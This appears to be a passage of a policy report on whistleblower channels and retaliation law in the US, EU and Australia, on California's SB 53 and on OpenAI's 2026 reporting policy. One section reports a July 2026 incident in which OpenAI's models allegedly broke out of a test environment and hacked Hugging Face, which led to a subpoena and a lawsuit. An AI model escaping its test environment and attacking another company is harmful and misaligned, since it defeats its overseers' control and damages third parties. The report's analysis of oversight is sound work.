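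About 90% of companies replied in time, which is evidence against the common charge that companies ignore their hotlines. But a prompt reply doesn't show that a company would investigate. Soltes asked for guidance rather than accusing anyone, partly because his university's lawyers worried about liability, and he sent no further information when companies asked for it. His study therefore can't show how a company would treat a real accusation against a senior manager.

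The replies also varied in quality. In the bribery question, a city council member who could influence planning decisions affecting the company wanted to use its car park for his child's school. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer without asking for more details, and just over half of them said to go ahead.

A company can also fail to act on the reports that a working hotline delivers. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who found that more than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft before anyone investigated properly. The theft cost ADT over $100,000, and acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

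Compulsory hotlines have also exposed top executives. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes a hotline tip at the chemicals company Chemours that led to the departure of its chief executive and chief financial officer, followed by federal investigations. Executives had delayed payments to suppliers to meet cash targets that affected their bonuses. Their conduct resembles the delayed invoices in Soltes's question, which some companies in his study considered ordinary cash management.

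The only figure for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's overall effect on detection is discouraging, but it is weak evidence. The management magazine strategy+business cites a study in which whistleblowers exposed 21% of detected frauds before the Act and 16% after it. That share could have fallen simply because auditors and regulators found more fraud. It would also leave out cases in which a company heard about a problem early and stopped it before it became a public scandal.

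### A weaker right for staff who stay inside

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave employees a financial reason to report outside the company. A person whose original information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Business groups feared that employees would bypass the hotlines that Sarbanes-Oxley had required companies to set up, and asked the SEC to make internal reporting a condition of any reward.

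The SEC's 2011 rules did not require employees to report internally first, but gave them reasons to do so. If someone tells the company and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats their report as made on the date they told the company, which gives them priority over anyone who reported after that date. The SEC can also pay more to people who used the company's channel.

The companies' fear that rewards would lead employees to bypass internal channels seems to have been exaggerated. Soltes cites a 2018 SEC figure that 83% of insiders who received awards for reporting to the agency had already raised the concern internally. The figure covers only successful tips, so it may not hold for other people who reported.

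Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation turned out to be a bigger problem for internal reporting. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data centre owner Digital Realty, said the company fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank either, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

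Sarbanes-Oxley still protects people who report only to their employer, but on worse terms. They have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Dodd-Frank protects people who have also reported to the SEC. It gives them years to sue directly in federal court and doubles the lost pay they can recover. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the ruling among the things AI staff should consider before raising a concern internally.

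This makes little sense as policy, even if the Court read the statute correctly. Federal law requires listed companies to have an internal channel, then gives employees who use only that channel a weaker claim than those who also write to the SEC. A well-advised accountant would report to both at once, which is close to what the companies had lobbied to prevent. Nobody seems to have measured how many employees changed their behaviour after the ruling, and many have probably never heard of it. A legislature writing an AI law could avoid the problem by defining protected reports to include those made through the required channel.

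### Deadlines in Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is much more specific than Sarbanes-Oxley. An employer must put an impartial person or department in charge of reports, acknowledge each report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months. Staff may go straight to a public authority instead. If an employee shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm was unrelated to the report.

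Member states can go further than the Directive requires. EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026), from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, gives Denmark as an example. Danish channels must accept anonymous reports, and courts can fine companies that fail to set up a channel or handle reports properly. The Directive requires penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers, obstructing their reports or revealing their identities, but it doesn't expressly require a penalty for having no channel.

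France had already tried the rule that US companies wanted. Its 2016 law required staff to report internally before going to an authority. The French parliament dropped that requirement in 2022 when it brought the law into line with the Directive. According to the EESC, this made the system more flexible and gave whistleblowers more legal certainty.

Only three or four EU countries, depending on the count, passed national laws to implement the Directive by the December 2021 deadline, and Estonia and Poland took until 2024. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took six governments to court over the delay, and the court fined all six. As of April 2026, however, Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026) listed none of the 27 countries as fully compliant and recorded no enforcement action over the substance of their laws.

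*Raising the Floor* (Devine, Feinstein and colleagues, 2026) scored each country's law against 20 standards of good practice. Ida Nowers summarises the results in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (2026). The average score was 14.2, and no country scored below 10 or above 18. The laws did well on who they protect, on banning retaliation and on voiding agreements that silence staff. They did worse on the remedies that determine whether a person who wins a case is better off for bringing it. Half fell short on full compensation, and 44.4% fell short on temporary relief while a case is pending.

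The laws scored lowest, at 14.8%, on protecting people who report problems as part of their normal job. This weakness would matter a lot in AI, because the staff most likely to discover a dangerous capability are those employed to look for it. If a tester loses their job after writing in a routine evaluation report that a model is unsafe, a law that protects only disclosures made outside normal duties might not help.

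*Raising the Floor* scores the text of the laws, not what companies do. Nowers cites two other studies on practice. Rebegea and Terracol (2026), in *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?*, found that penalties ranged from €15 to €1 million and that authorities rarely imposed them. The VoiceGuard research project interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, such as lawyers and judges, in six countries. It found that internal channels were often "compliance theatre", in which reports vanished and the organisation's first impulse was to discredit whoever made them.

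Luxembourg stood out because 80% of respondents there felt their employer had handled the report professionally. But VoiceGuard interviewed only 16 whistleblowers in all, so this may mean four people out of five. People whose reports went smoothly also seldom volunteer for such studies, so the interviews are better evidence of how channels fail than of how often they fail.

Ireland has protected whistleblowers since 2014, and in 2023 it extended compulsory reporting channels to private employers and moved the burden of proof to the employer. *The Penalisation Paradox* (2026), by Lewis Silkin, a law firm writing for employers, reports that claims of retaliation short of dismissal rose from 20 in 2020 to 474 in 2025. Ireland's employment tribunal heard 115 such claims in 2025 and 2026, of which two succeeded.

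The firm thinks many claims were personal grievances, which the law doesn't cover, and that others failed because the worker couldn't show any harm. The count also leaves out settlements. The firm cites a broader study, which also includes other types of whistleblowing claim and found that 10.3% of 428 decisions since 2015 favoured the worker. Shifting the burden of proof helped far fewer people than one might have expected. Workers no longer had to prove that the report had caused the punishment, but they first had to show that the employer had penalised them and that this had harmed them unjustifiably. The law presumes that a report is protected, though an employer can challenge that. Just over a third of the cases heard in 2025 failed on one of these points.

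None of these sources can show whether retaliation became less common after the Directive, because governments do not collect comparable figures. The EESC has asked for systematic data on procedures, outcomes and follow-up. The Commission is evaluating the Directive, but in late November 2026 it was still discussing a study's preliminary findings, according to a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission.

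### Australia checks the policies

Unlike the SEC and the European Commission, Australia's regulator read a sample of the whistleblower policies companies had produced. The 2019 reform strengthened whistleblower protection from July of that year and, from January 2020, required public companies, large private companies and pension fund trustees to have a whistleblower policy and make it available to staff. The policy has to explain how to make a protected report and to whom, how the company will investigate, and how it will protect the reporter.

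The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, examined 102 of these policies in the year to June 2021. Most did not fully meet the law, according to *Whistleblower policies and the compliance gap* (2021), a speech by ASIC commissioner Sean Hughes. About a third gave incomplete or inaccurate information about legal protection, 40% did not properly explain who qualified for it, and nearly half did not fully list the people to whom staff could report.

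Some of these defects could hurt the people who relied on the policy. Several companies encouraged staff to raise concerns with their manager first, without warning them that the conversation might not be legally protected. An employee who followed this advice could have faced retaliation and had no legal claim.

Reports to ASIC itself rose from 278 in the year before the reform to 817 two years later. Hughes acknowledged that many factors contributed to the increase, which doesn't show whether internal channels got better or worse.

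In October 2021, ASIC wrote to chief executives asking them to review their policies. Four years later it published the answers of 134 companies to a detailed questionnaire. The companies reported on themselves, so ASIC (2025) probably gives a flattering picture. Together the companies had received 8,095 reports in a year, but 13 of them accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total. Another 30 had received none, including six with more than 2,500 employees. ASIC treats a zero as a reason to ask whether staff know about and trust the channel, though it accepts that some companies may have had little to report.

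The most useful figures relate training to the number of reports. The table gives the median number of reports per 100 employees.

| Company size | No training | Training on joining only | Regular training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 employees | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 to 2,499 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 2,500 to 4,999 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 or more | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

At every company size, those with regular training received more reports. Training may not be the cause, since a company that wants to hear bad news will probably also encourage reporting in other ways. But the pattern shows that companies under the same legal duty can have very different channels. A single AI developer would also produce little data. At the overall median of 0.22 reports per 100 employees, a company with 2,000 employees would receive four or five reports a year, and most of them might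 well be about workplace disputes.

It is hard to tell how much ASIC's letter improved matters. In 2021, close to a third of the policies mentioned no way of monitoring whether they worked. In 2025, 30% of companies said they never reviewed the effectiveness of their programmes. The samples and questions differ, so these figures don't prove that nothing changed, but they don't suggest rapid progress either. Neither kind of review was compulsory, which may be part of the reason. ASIC now plans to write individually to the companies with the weakest practices.

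### What separates a working channel from a formal one?

A report has to reach someone who is able and willing to act on it, and formal independence does not guarantee this. Sarbanes-Oxley assigned the role to independent directors. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members judged an allegation against senior executives and decided how much to spend investigating it. The experiment suggests that such members may not investigate anonymous allegations sufficiently.

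According to the Journal of Accountancy, committee members found anonymous reports less credible than signed ones, and a study of 84 senior internal auditors had similar results. strategy+business points out that a director who pursues an allegation energetically could risk their own position if the company then has to correct its published profits.

Even if a law guarantees that staff can report anonymously, the people who receive an anonymous report may take it less seriously. Journal of Accountancy recommends that investigators follow the same steps for every report, signed or not. Anonymous two-way messaging like Anthropic's should also help.

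ASIC's figures complicate the case against relying on legal departments to handle reports, and they do not support the idea that lawyers routinely suppress complaints. On average, companies whose legal teams investigated reports confirmed 39% of those that qualified for protection, compared with 26% where human resources investigated and 29% where a dedicated whistleblowing team did. However, these averages come from a small number of companies, and legal teams may receive stronger cases. The figures also don't show what happened to the people who made the reports.

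Reporters who hear nothing back can't tell whether the company acted. The EU's three-month deadline for feedback is meant to prevent this, but a company can meet it with a short message that the case is closed. Soltes found that several companies refused in advance to share the outcome of an investigation, usually because it might involve disciplining a colleague. Privacy is a much weaker reason for silence when the concern is technical. For example, a law could require a company to tell a tester who reported a skipped evaluation whether it has since run the test and what changed as a result. The company could share this without disclosing personnel information.

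Companies also respond to the penalties they expect. US prosecutors and courts already treat an effective hotline as a reason for leniency, and Soltes notes that a good compliance system can cut a company's fine by as much as 95%. Yet prosecutors have typically relied on the company's own evidence that the system worked. Soltes suggests that investigators should call the hotline before giving a company any credit for it. In his sample, companies with more past violations were more likely to discourage staff from reporting anonymously.

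### The case for requiring a channel anyway

Most of this record exists only because of the mandates, which weakens it as a case for leaving companies alone. ASIC could judge 102 policies against a legal standard because Parliament had set one. Soltes could treat a dead phone line as a failure to meet a duty, and he could find most of the phone numbers because stock exchanges require companies to publish their codes of conduct. Outside researchers assessing AI developers have had to score whatever the companies chose to disclose. A regulator can inspect a poor channel and order the company to fix it, but it can do neither if the company has no channel and no duty to have one.

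Mandates also reach companies that would never set up reporting channels voluntarily. A voluntary system tends to produce better channels at companies that already care about their reputation with safety researchers, while staff at other companies get nothing. The British government now seems to share this view. Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) reports that the government is consulting on compulsory whistleblowing procedures, 28 years after Parliament passed the country's whistleblower protection law.

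However, a bad channel can be worse than none if people trust it, as with the Australian policies that sent staff to their managers. A company can also use an obscure hotline in its own defence, which leaves employees who did not know about it worse off than if there had been no hotline. Soltes recounts that when 21st Century Fox was accused of ignoring a television host's misconduct, it replied that no employee had ever reported the misconduct on the company's hotline. People familiar with the company said staff had not been told that a hotline existed. Fox answered that it had run one for more than a decade but had only recently begun to draw attention to it.

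The argument for mandates therefore depends on someone inspecting the reporting channels. In the United States, checking hotlines fell outside auditors' usual work, and regulators had historically not done it either. In Europe, penalties have been rare. Australia did inspect, but it began by sending letters, and a company that ignored one could reasonably expect another before being fined.

Inspection would be much easier in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A regulator could adapt Soltes's method and send each developer a test report through its staff channel, alleging that the company had skipped a required evaluation. The chief executive could agree to the exercise beforehand without knowing the date. A few weeks later, the regulator could check who had read the report, whether that person understood it, and whether they had been able to reach anyone with the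 power to stop a release.

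## What did California require, and did company policies change?

California's SB 53 put a reporting channel and protection from retaliation into a single law. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Eleven days later, OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy more than four times as long as its old one. OpenAI said it had already been revising the policy, and the new text leaves out several of the law's requirements, so the law may have had less effect than the timing suggests.

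### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its ban on retaliation to every frontier developer but requires only large ones to run a reporting channel. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

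The ban protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that leads to harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities almost certainly qualifies, while an engineer working on a chatbot's billing system probably doesn't.

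A covered employee can report that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

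- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The employee can take the concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists. The final law settles LawAI's earlier doubt about individual agreements, because it forbids both contracts and company policies that prevent these reports.

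A large developer's channel must accept anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Beyond that, the law requires only a "reasonable internal process", so companies can choose who investigates and how. All frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, for example by permanently displaying a notice at work or by sending them a written notice each year that they acknowledge.

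An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant a temporary order while the case continues and keep it in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to grant one, the judge must consider whether the alleged retaliation would discourage other staff from using their rights. For someone with unvested equity, such an order could be the most valuable remedy in the law. If it keeps them in the job, their shares continue to vest, and no court has to estimate their value later.

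### When a broken promise becomes a violation

Before 2026, a tester who reported a skipped evaluation was usually reporting something legal, even if it broke the company's own safety framework. SB 53 changed this by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework says it will run a certain evaluation before release, skipping that evaluation now breaks state law, even though no law requires the evaluation itself.

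California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a superior or the government, so it now applies to these breaches. An engineer outside the safety team who learns of the skipped evaluation is therefore protected when reporting it, even though they are not a covered employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts the wider range of reportable safety problems as the law's major success. The change should also help employees whose reports contain trade secrets, because federal immunity for disclosing them confidentially to officials depends on a suspected violation of law.

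SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban would cover Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, which publicly misdescribed its test results. An employee could report the misleading statement without having to prove that the release was illegal.

How much protection this gives depends on what the company promised. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no standard for any of them, and an employee can't easily show that a company broke a vague commitment. A company can also remove a commitment before breaking it, although it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might be legal unless the company misled the public about it.

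### Two standards of belief

An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause for protection from retaliation.

Suppose a tester hears from a colleague that the company skipped its biological weapons evaluation before a release, believes it, and reports it anonymously. In fact, another team had run the evaluation a week earlier, and the tester could have found this in the test log. The tester was entitled to use the channel because the report was honest, but a court might still decide that a reasonable person would have checked the log. If a manager identifies the tester because only three people had heard the rumour, and then dismisses them, the tester may have no claim under SB 53. LawAI points out this mismatch between the standard for using the channel and the standard for legal protection.

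An employee can have reasonable cause and still be wrong, and LawAI considers the standard generally favourable to whistleblowers. If the colleague had been in charge of the evaluation, or if the tester had been unable to open the log, the same report would probably have qualified. But people who report early usually have the least evidence, and the channel exists mainly to get early warnings. The simplest solution would be to protect every report that the channel must accept.

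SB 53 may also leave some reports made through the company's own channel unprotected. Within the company, it protects reports to a superior or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, and a compliance officer who runs the hotline may be neither. The general statute protects reports to any employee with authority to investigate, but only if they concern a violation of law, so it does not cover a report of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. A court would probably protect that report anyway, since SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, but the tester would have to rely on the court doing so.

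### Which companies and workers does it cover?

LawAI concluded that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers and OpenAI was the only large one. That count now looks too low. Anthropic treats itself as covered. xAI must count the revenue of companies under common control, which probably includes SpaceX because Elon Musk controls both. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test and have very likely begun training models above the computing threshold. SB 53 creates no public register, and developers often keep their training figures private, so outsiders can't confirm the full list.

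The protection that workers get depends on their role and on what they report.

| Person reporting | A violation of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | SB 53 and the general statute | SB 53 |
| Other employee | The general statute | Neither |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Neither | Neither |

The law's worst omission is probably contractors, in the bottom row. Frontier companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). They may see a dangerous result before most employees do, and a company can end their contract without dismissing anyone. LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. An outside evaluation firm could not make that argument.

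The line between the first two rows is also unclear. LawAI says a broad reading of "covered employee" could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually have to decide which reading is right, but employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report.

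*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is arbitrary and too hard to meet. LawAI makes a similar complaint and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person. Under SB 53, a cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out is not a catastrophic risk, however much damage it might do, unless one of the other conditions applies. These limits matter less when the company has broken its framework, because a violation doesn't have to meet the threshold.

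SB 53 left the penalty for retaliation at $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. Whether the employee can recover losses matters more, and lawyers disagree about it. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), whistleblowers can get only court orders and attorney's fees. LawAI expects that they can also claim damages. SB 53 lists only orders and fees but provides them in addition to the remedies in other California laws.

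An employee who reports a violation can therefore also sue under the general statute. The right to compensation is less clear for someone who reports a catastrophic danger that involves no violation, although Luskin thinks California's court-made exception to at-will employment might cover such a claim. Protecting these reports was SB 53's main addition to whistleblower law.

The duty to run a reporting channel is also hard to enforce. The $1 million penalty applies to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a framework, but not to a missing or defective channel, because the legislature put that duty in a different part of California law. Nor does SB 53 assign anyone to inspect the channels, although experience in other countries suggests that many would have faults.

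### How the bill became narrower

The bill's original whistleblower provisions were broader in most respects. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators changed "employee" to "covered employee" in both the retaliation ban and the channel requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists many other changes. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped compulsory independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

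Legislators made one change in the opposite direction, lowering the threshold for people killed or seriously injured from 100 to 50. The higher figure appears in an early draft on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation.

The Assembly committee says legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, but it doesn't say which concern led them to exclude contractors. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. They argued that existing law already covered AI and that illegality was the only clear standard for employees and companies. They also said researchers may reasonably disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger".

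The worry about subjective judgements is fair, since a company can't easily train managers to recognise a protected report if experts disagree about the danger. But the trade groups' claim that existing law was enough is weak, because conduct can be dangerous without being illegal, as Newsom's own expert report had pointed out. They also cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of public danger, but its retaliation rules mainly concern fraud.

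Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 was also a political reason to compromise. That bill, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, was stricter and also contained whistleblower protections. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) gives industry lobbying as the main reason SB 53 was weakened. That fits the committee's list, although the cuts may also have been needed to get Newsom's signature. Dropping the audits made the narrowing of the whistleblower provisions more harmful, because without an independent auditor, staff may be the only people who can tell the state that a company has broken its framework.

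Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter that the committee quotes, it praised the "clear whistleblower protections" and said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, opposed the bill. The groups behind the joint letter opposed it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI is not listed as a supporter or an opponent.

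Later reports say OpenAI opposed SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, before SB 53 existed, so it probably refers to SB 1047. The technology news site The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. It doesn't name the laws, so its report doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's support for SB 53. A company can also oppose a bill for reasons unrelated to its whistleblower provisions.

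### OpenAI's policy before and after

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has 13 pages, including an appendix for particular countries.

| Subject | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Officers, employees and extended workers | Also agents, interns and anyone else providing services |
| Safety concerns | Violations of laws or company policies on safe AI | Any good-faith concern that a product could cause harm |
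| Disputes over launches | Go to the team responsible | Compliance reviews them with experts and can involve senior leaders or a board committee |
| Meaning of good faith | No definition | A reasonable belief |
| Internal recipients | Manager, human resources, legal team or anonymous line | Adds the compliance team, which manages the anonymous line |
| Feedback | Case by case, if the reporter gives a name | Deadlines for misconduct reports; notice when a safety review ends |
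| Retaliation | A ban without a definition | A ban that also covers subtler acts such as isolating someone |
| Reports to authorities | OpenAI does not prohibit them | Staff need not tell OpenAI first and have protection from retaliation |
| Tracing anonymous reporters | An express ban | No express ban |

The tester benefits most from the 2026 policy's broader definition of a safety concern. Under the 2024 policy, OpenAI would probably have treated a complaint that an evaluation was too easy as a disagreement about a launch and sent it to the team that had made the decision. The 2026 policy explicitly lets staff escalate concerns about weak safeguards, gaps in launch processes and breaches of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

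But OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For a safety concern, it promises to tell the reporter when the review has ended but sets no deadline. It says the review is not a formal investigation. The aim is to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, so a review could end by confirming that senior staff knew about the weak evaluation and released the model anyway.

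OpenAI could treat a skipped evaluation as either a safety concern or misconduct. It lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it treats violations of law and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If the framework contains the commitments that SB 53 makes binding, breaking one is also a violation of law. The tester would have good reason to report the skipped evaluation as a violation of law and ask for the faster misconduct process, because the deadlines that earned OpenAI full marks in the Future of Life Institute's index might not apply otherwise.

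In 2024, OpenAI expressly prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the anonymous line. The longer 2026 policy leaves out this ban, though OpenAI may still have it in another policy. The 2026 policy instead says that OpenAI cannot access metadata that would reveal the reporter's identity. That is useful, but a manager could still guess the author from the content of the report, which was the risk in the Barclays case.

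The new definition of good faith is a mixed improvement too. OpenAI protects people with a "reasonable belief" and excludes those who knowingly make false reports, but doesn't say what happens to someone who is honest but careless. That person can use the channel under SB 53 but may have no protection under either the law or the policy. But OpenAI has dropped its request that staff not carry out their own investigations. That request could have stopped a tester from checking the log and forming a reasonable belief.

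AIWI, which had sent OpenAI a review of the old policy, found in a preliminary assessment that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. These included three of the five it considered critical: a central role for the compliance team, a separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines. AIWI found no appeals process and no commitment to measure how well the system works, and it could not tell how independent the compliance team was.

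AIWI also found several SB 53 duties missing from OpenAI's policy, which does not promise monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, a regular notice of SB 53 rights, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. SB 53 does not require a separate process for those complaints, but it does require the company to withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it.

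OpenAI can do all these things without mentioning them in its policy, so the omissions don't show that it is breaking the law. But they make it harder for staff to notice if it is. For example, a tester who has read only the policy may not know that the law requires monthly updates, and may assume that silence is normal instead of complaining when an update fails to arrive.

### Better terms in Europe

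OpenAI grants some protections only in the policy's country appendix. In EU countries where it has 50 or more employees, it will not reveal a reporter's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, the policy limits disclosure of the reporter's name to a limited number of people who need to know it, but doesn't require consent. Staff in the EU can also ask to meet the compliance team.

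The EU terms cover former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and people who help a reporter, where EU law requires it. They include a statement that going to the media may be legally protected if internal or official reports have failed, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The main text has no similar statement about the media.

OpenAI wrote both sets of terms at the same time, presumably with the same lawyers and the same attitude to whistleblowers, so the main difference between the two cases is the law that applies. OpenAI could have given everyone the European consent rule with little apparent difficulty, but it did not do so in the policy. This supports the view that companies sometimes adopt protections only where the law requires them.

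It doesn't show that a law produces those protections quickly. The EU adopted its Directive in 2019, and AIWI says OpenAI is subject to it, but OpenAI's 2024 policy had no European terms. OpenAI may have had a separate policy for its European staff. If it didn't, a binding law had little visible effect on what OpenAI told staff until the 2026 revision.

### Did SB 53 cause the revision?

OpenAI had several possible, overlapping reasons to rewrite its policy. It had opened its anonymous line in April 2024, according to the statement published with the new policy (OpenAI, 2026). That was a month before the public row over its exit agreements and more than 20 months before SB 53 took effect. AIWI's campaign for published policies and the signing of SB 53 both came in the six months before the revised policy was published.

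AIWI reports that OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI sent its review. AIWI therefore may not deserve credit for all eight improvements, especially since its recommendations drew on established standards that OpenAI's lawyers could have consulted. SB 53 could still have caused the changes. Legislators had been debating the bill, including its anonymous channel, since early 2025, so a company that expected it to pass could have begun revising its policy months before the governor signed it.

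The policy's content is better evidence of SB 53's influence than the dates are. OpenAI tells staff that they can use the California Attorney General's hotline to report potentially catastrophic safety problems or violations of SB 53, and it links to the law. It would have had no reason to write that passage without SB 53. The two-day deadline for acknowledging reports has a different origin, since SB 53 sets no such deadline and the EU allows seven days. California also did not require OpenAI to accept concerns about biased or misleading outputs, or to publish the policy.

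The missing duties also make it less likely that OpenAI wrote the policy mainly to comply with SB 53, since a compliance document would normally mention monthly updates. But a cautious lawyer might leave a statutory duty out of a company policy to avoid creating a second promise that an employee could try to enforce.

Other companies provide a weak comparison. The timing of Anthropic's February revision fits a legal deadline, but the revision also followed changes to the company's safety framework. Google reported no change to its arrangements, and Meta had not finished its procedure for catastrophic risks five months after the law took effect. If SB 53 covers both Google and Meta, its effects were uneven, although Google may already have had a compliant system.

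SB 53 probably led OpenAI to add the California-specific provisions to its policy, and it may have sped up the other changes. The hotline came earlier, and OpenAI went beyond the law in several places, which supports the company-first view. The European appendix is evidence against that view. A draft of the new policy from before September 2025 would settle much of the argument by showing what OpenAI planned to offer before Newsom signed the bill.

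### Enforcement so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 or a penalty for a missing or defective reporting channel. The lack of lawsuits is not surprising in the law's first year, since retaliation cases take time and many settle privately. The state also does not appear to have published guidance on who counts as a covered employee. The disputes over damages and coverage therefore remain unresolved.

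California has acted against OpenAI over a different matter, a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the attack and a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. The office also asked anyone with information about these or similar incidents to come forward. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

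California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges a public nuisance and a violation of its law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The case may therefore never test SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and he blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court has not yet assessed these allegations.

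If Bonta is right, some OpenAI staff could probably have foreseen the attack too. There is no public information on whether any of them used the anonymous line beforehand, or what happened if they did. That information would be the best evidence so far of how the policy works.

It is also uncertain whether SB 53 would have protected such a warning. A break-in at one company might not threaten 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so an employee might have struggled to show a catastrophic risk. The employee would have had a stronger claim that the test environment breached OpenAI's published framework, which has to address cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, but would have needed to identify a specific commitment that the company was breaking.

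OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, after the attack. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass another company's security controls and expose that company's confidential information. As Engadget reported them, the proposals covered monitoring and cybersecurity but did not include changes to the reporting channel or the protection for people who use it.

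The Attorney General's anonymised summaries, which National Law Review expects from January 2027, should provide the first official figures on whistleblower reports that reach the Attorney General. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how often staff use the internal channels, so a developer could receive no internal reports for a year without anyone outside the company knowing.

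## What have the EU, Congress and other states chosen?

California put a reporting channel and protection from retaliation into one law. The EU does the same for a much larger group of employers. The main bill in Congress would protect staff without requiring companies to give them a channel. New York and Illinois rely largely on general whistleblower laws that predate their rules on frontier AI.

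### The EU extends a law it already had

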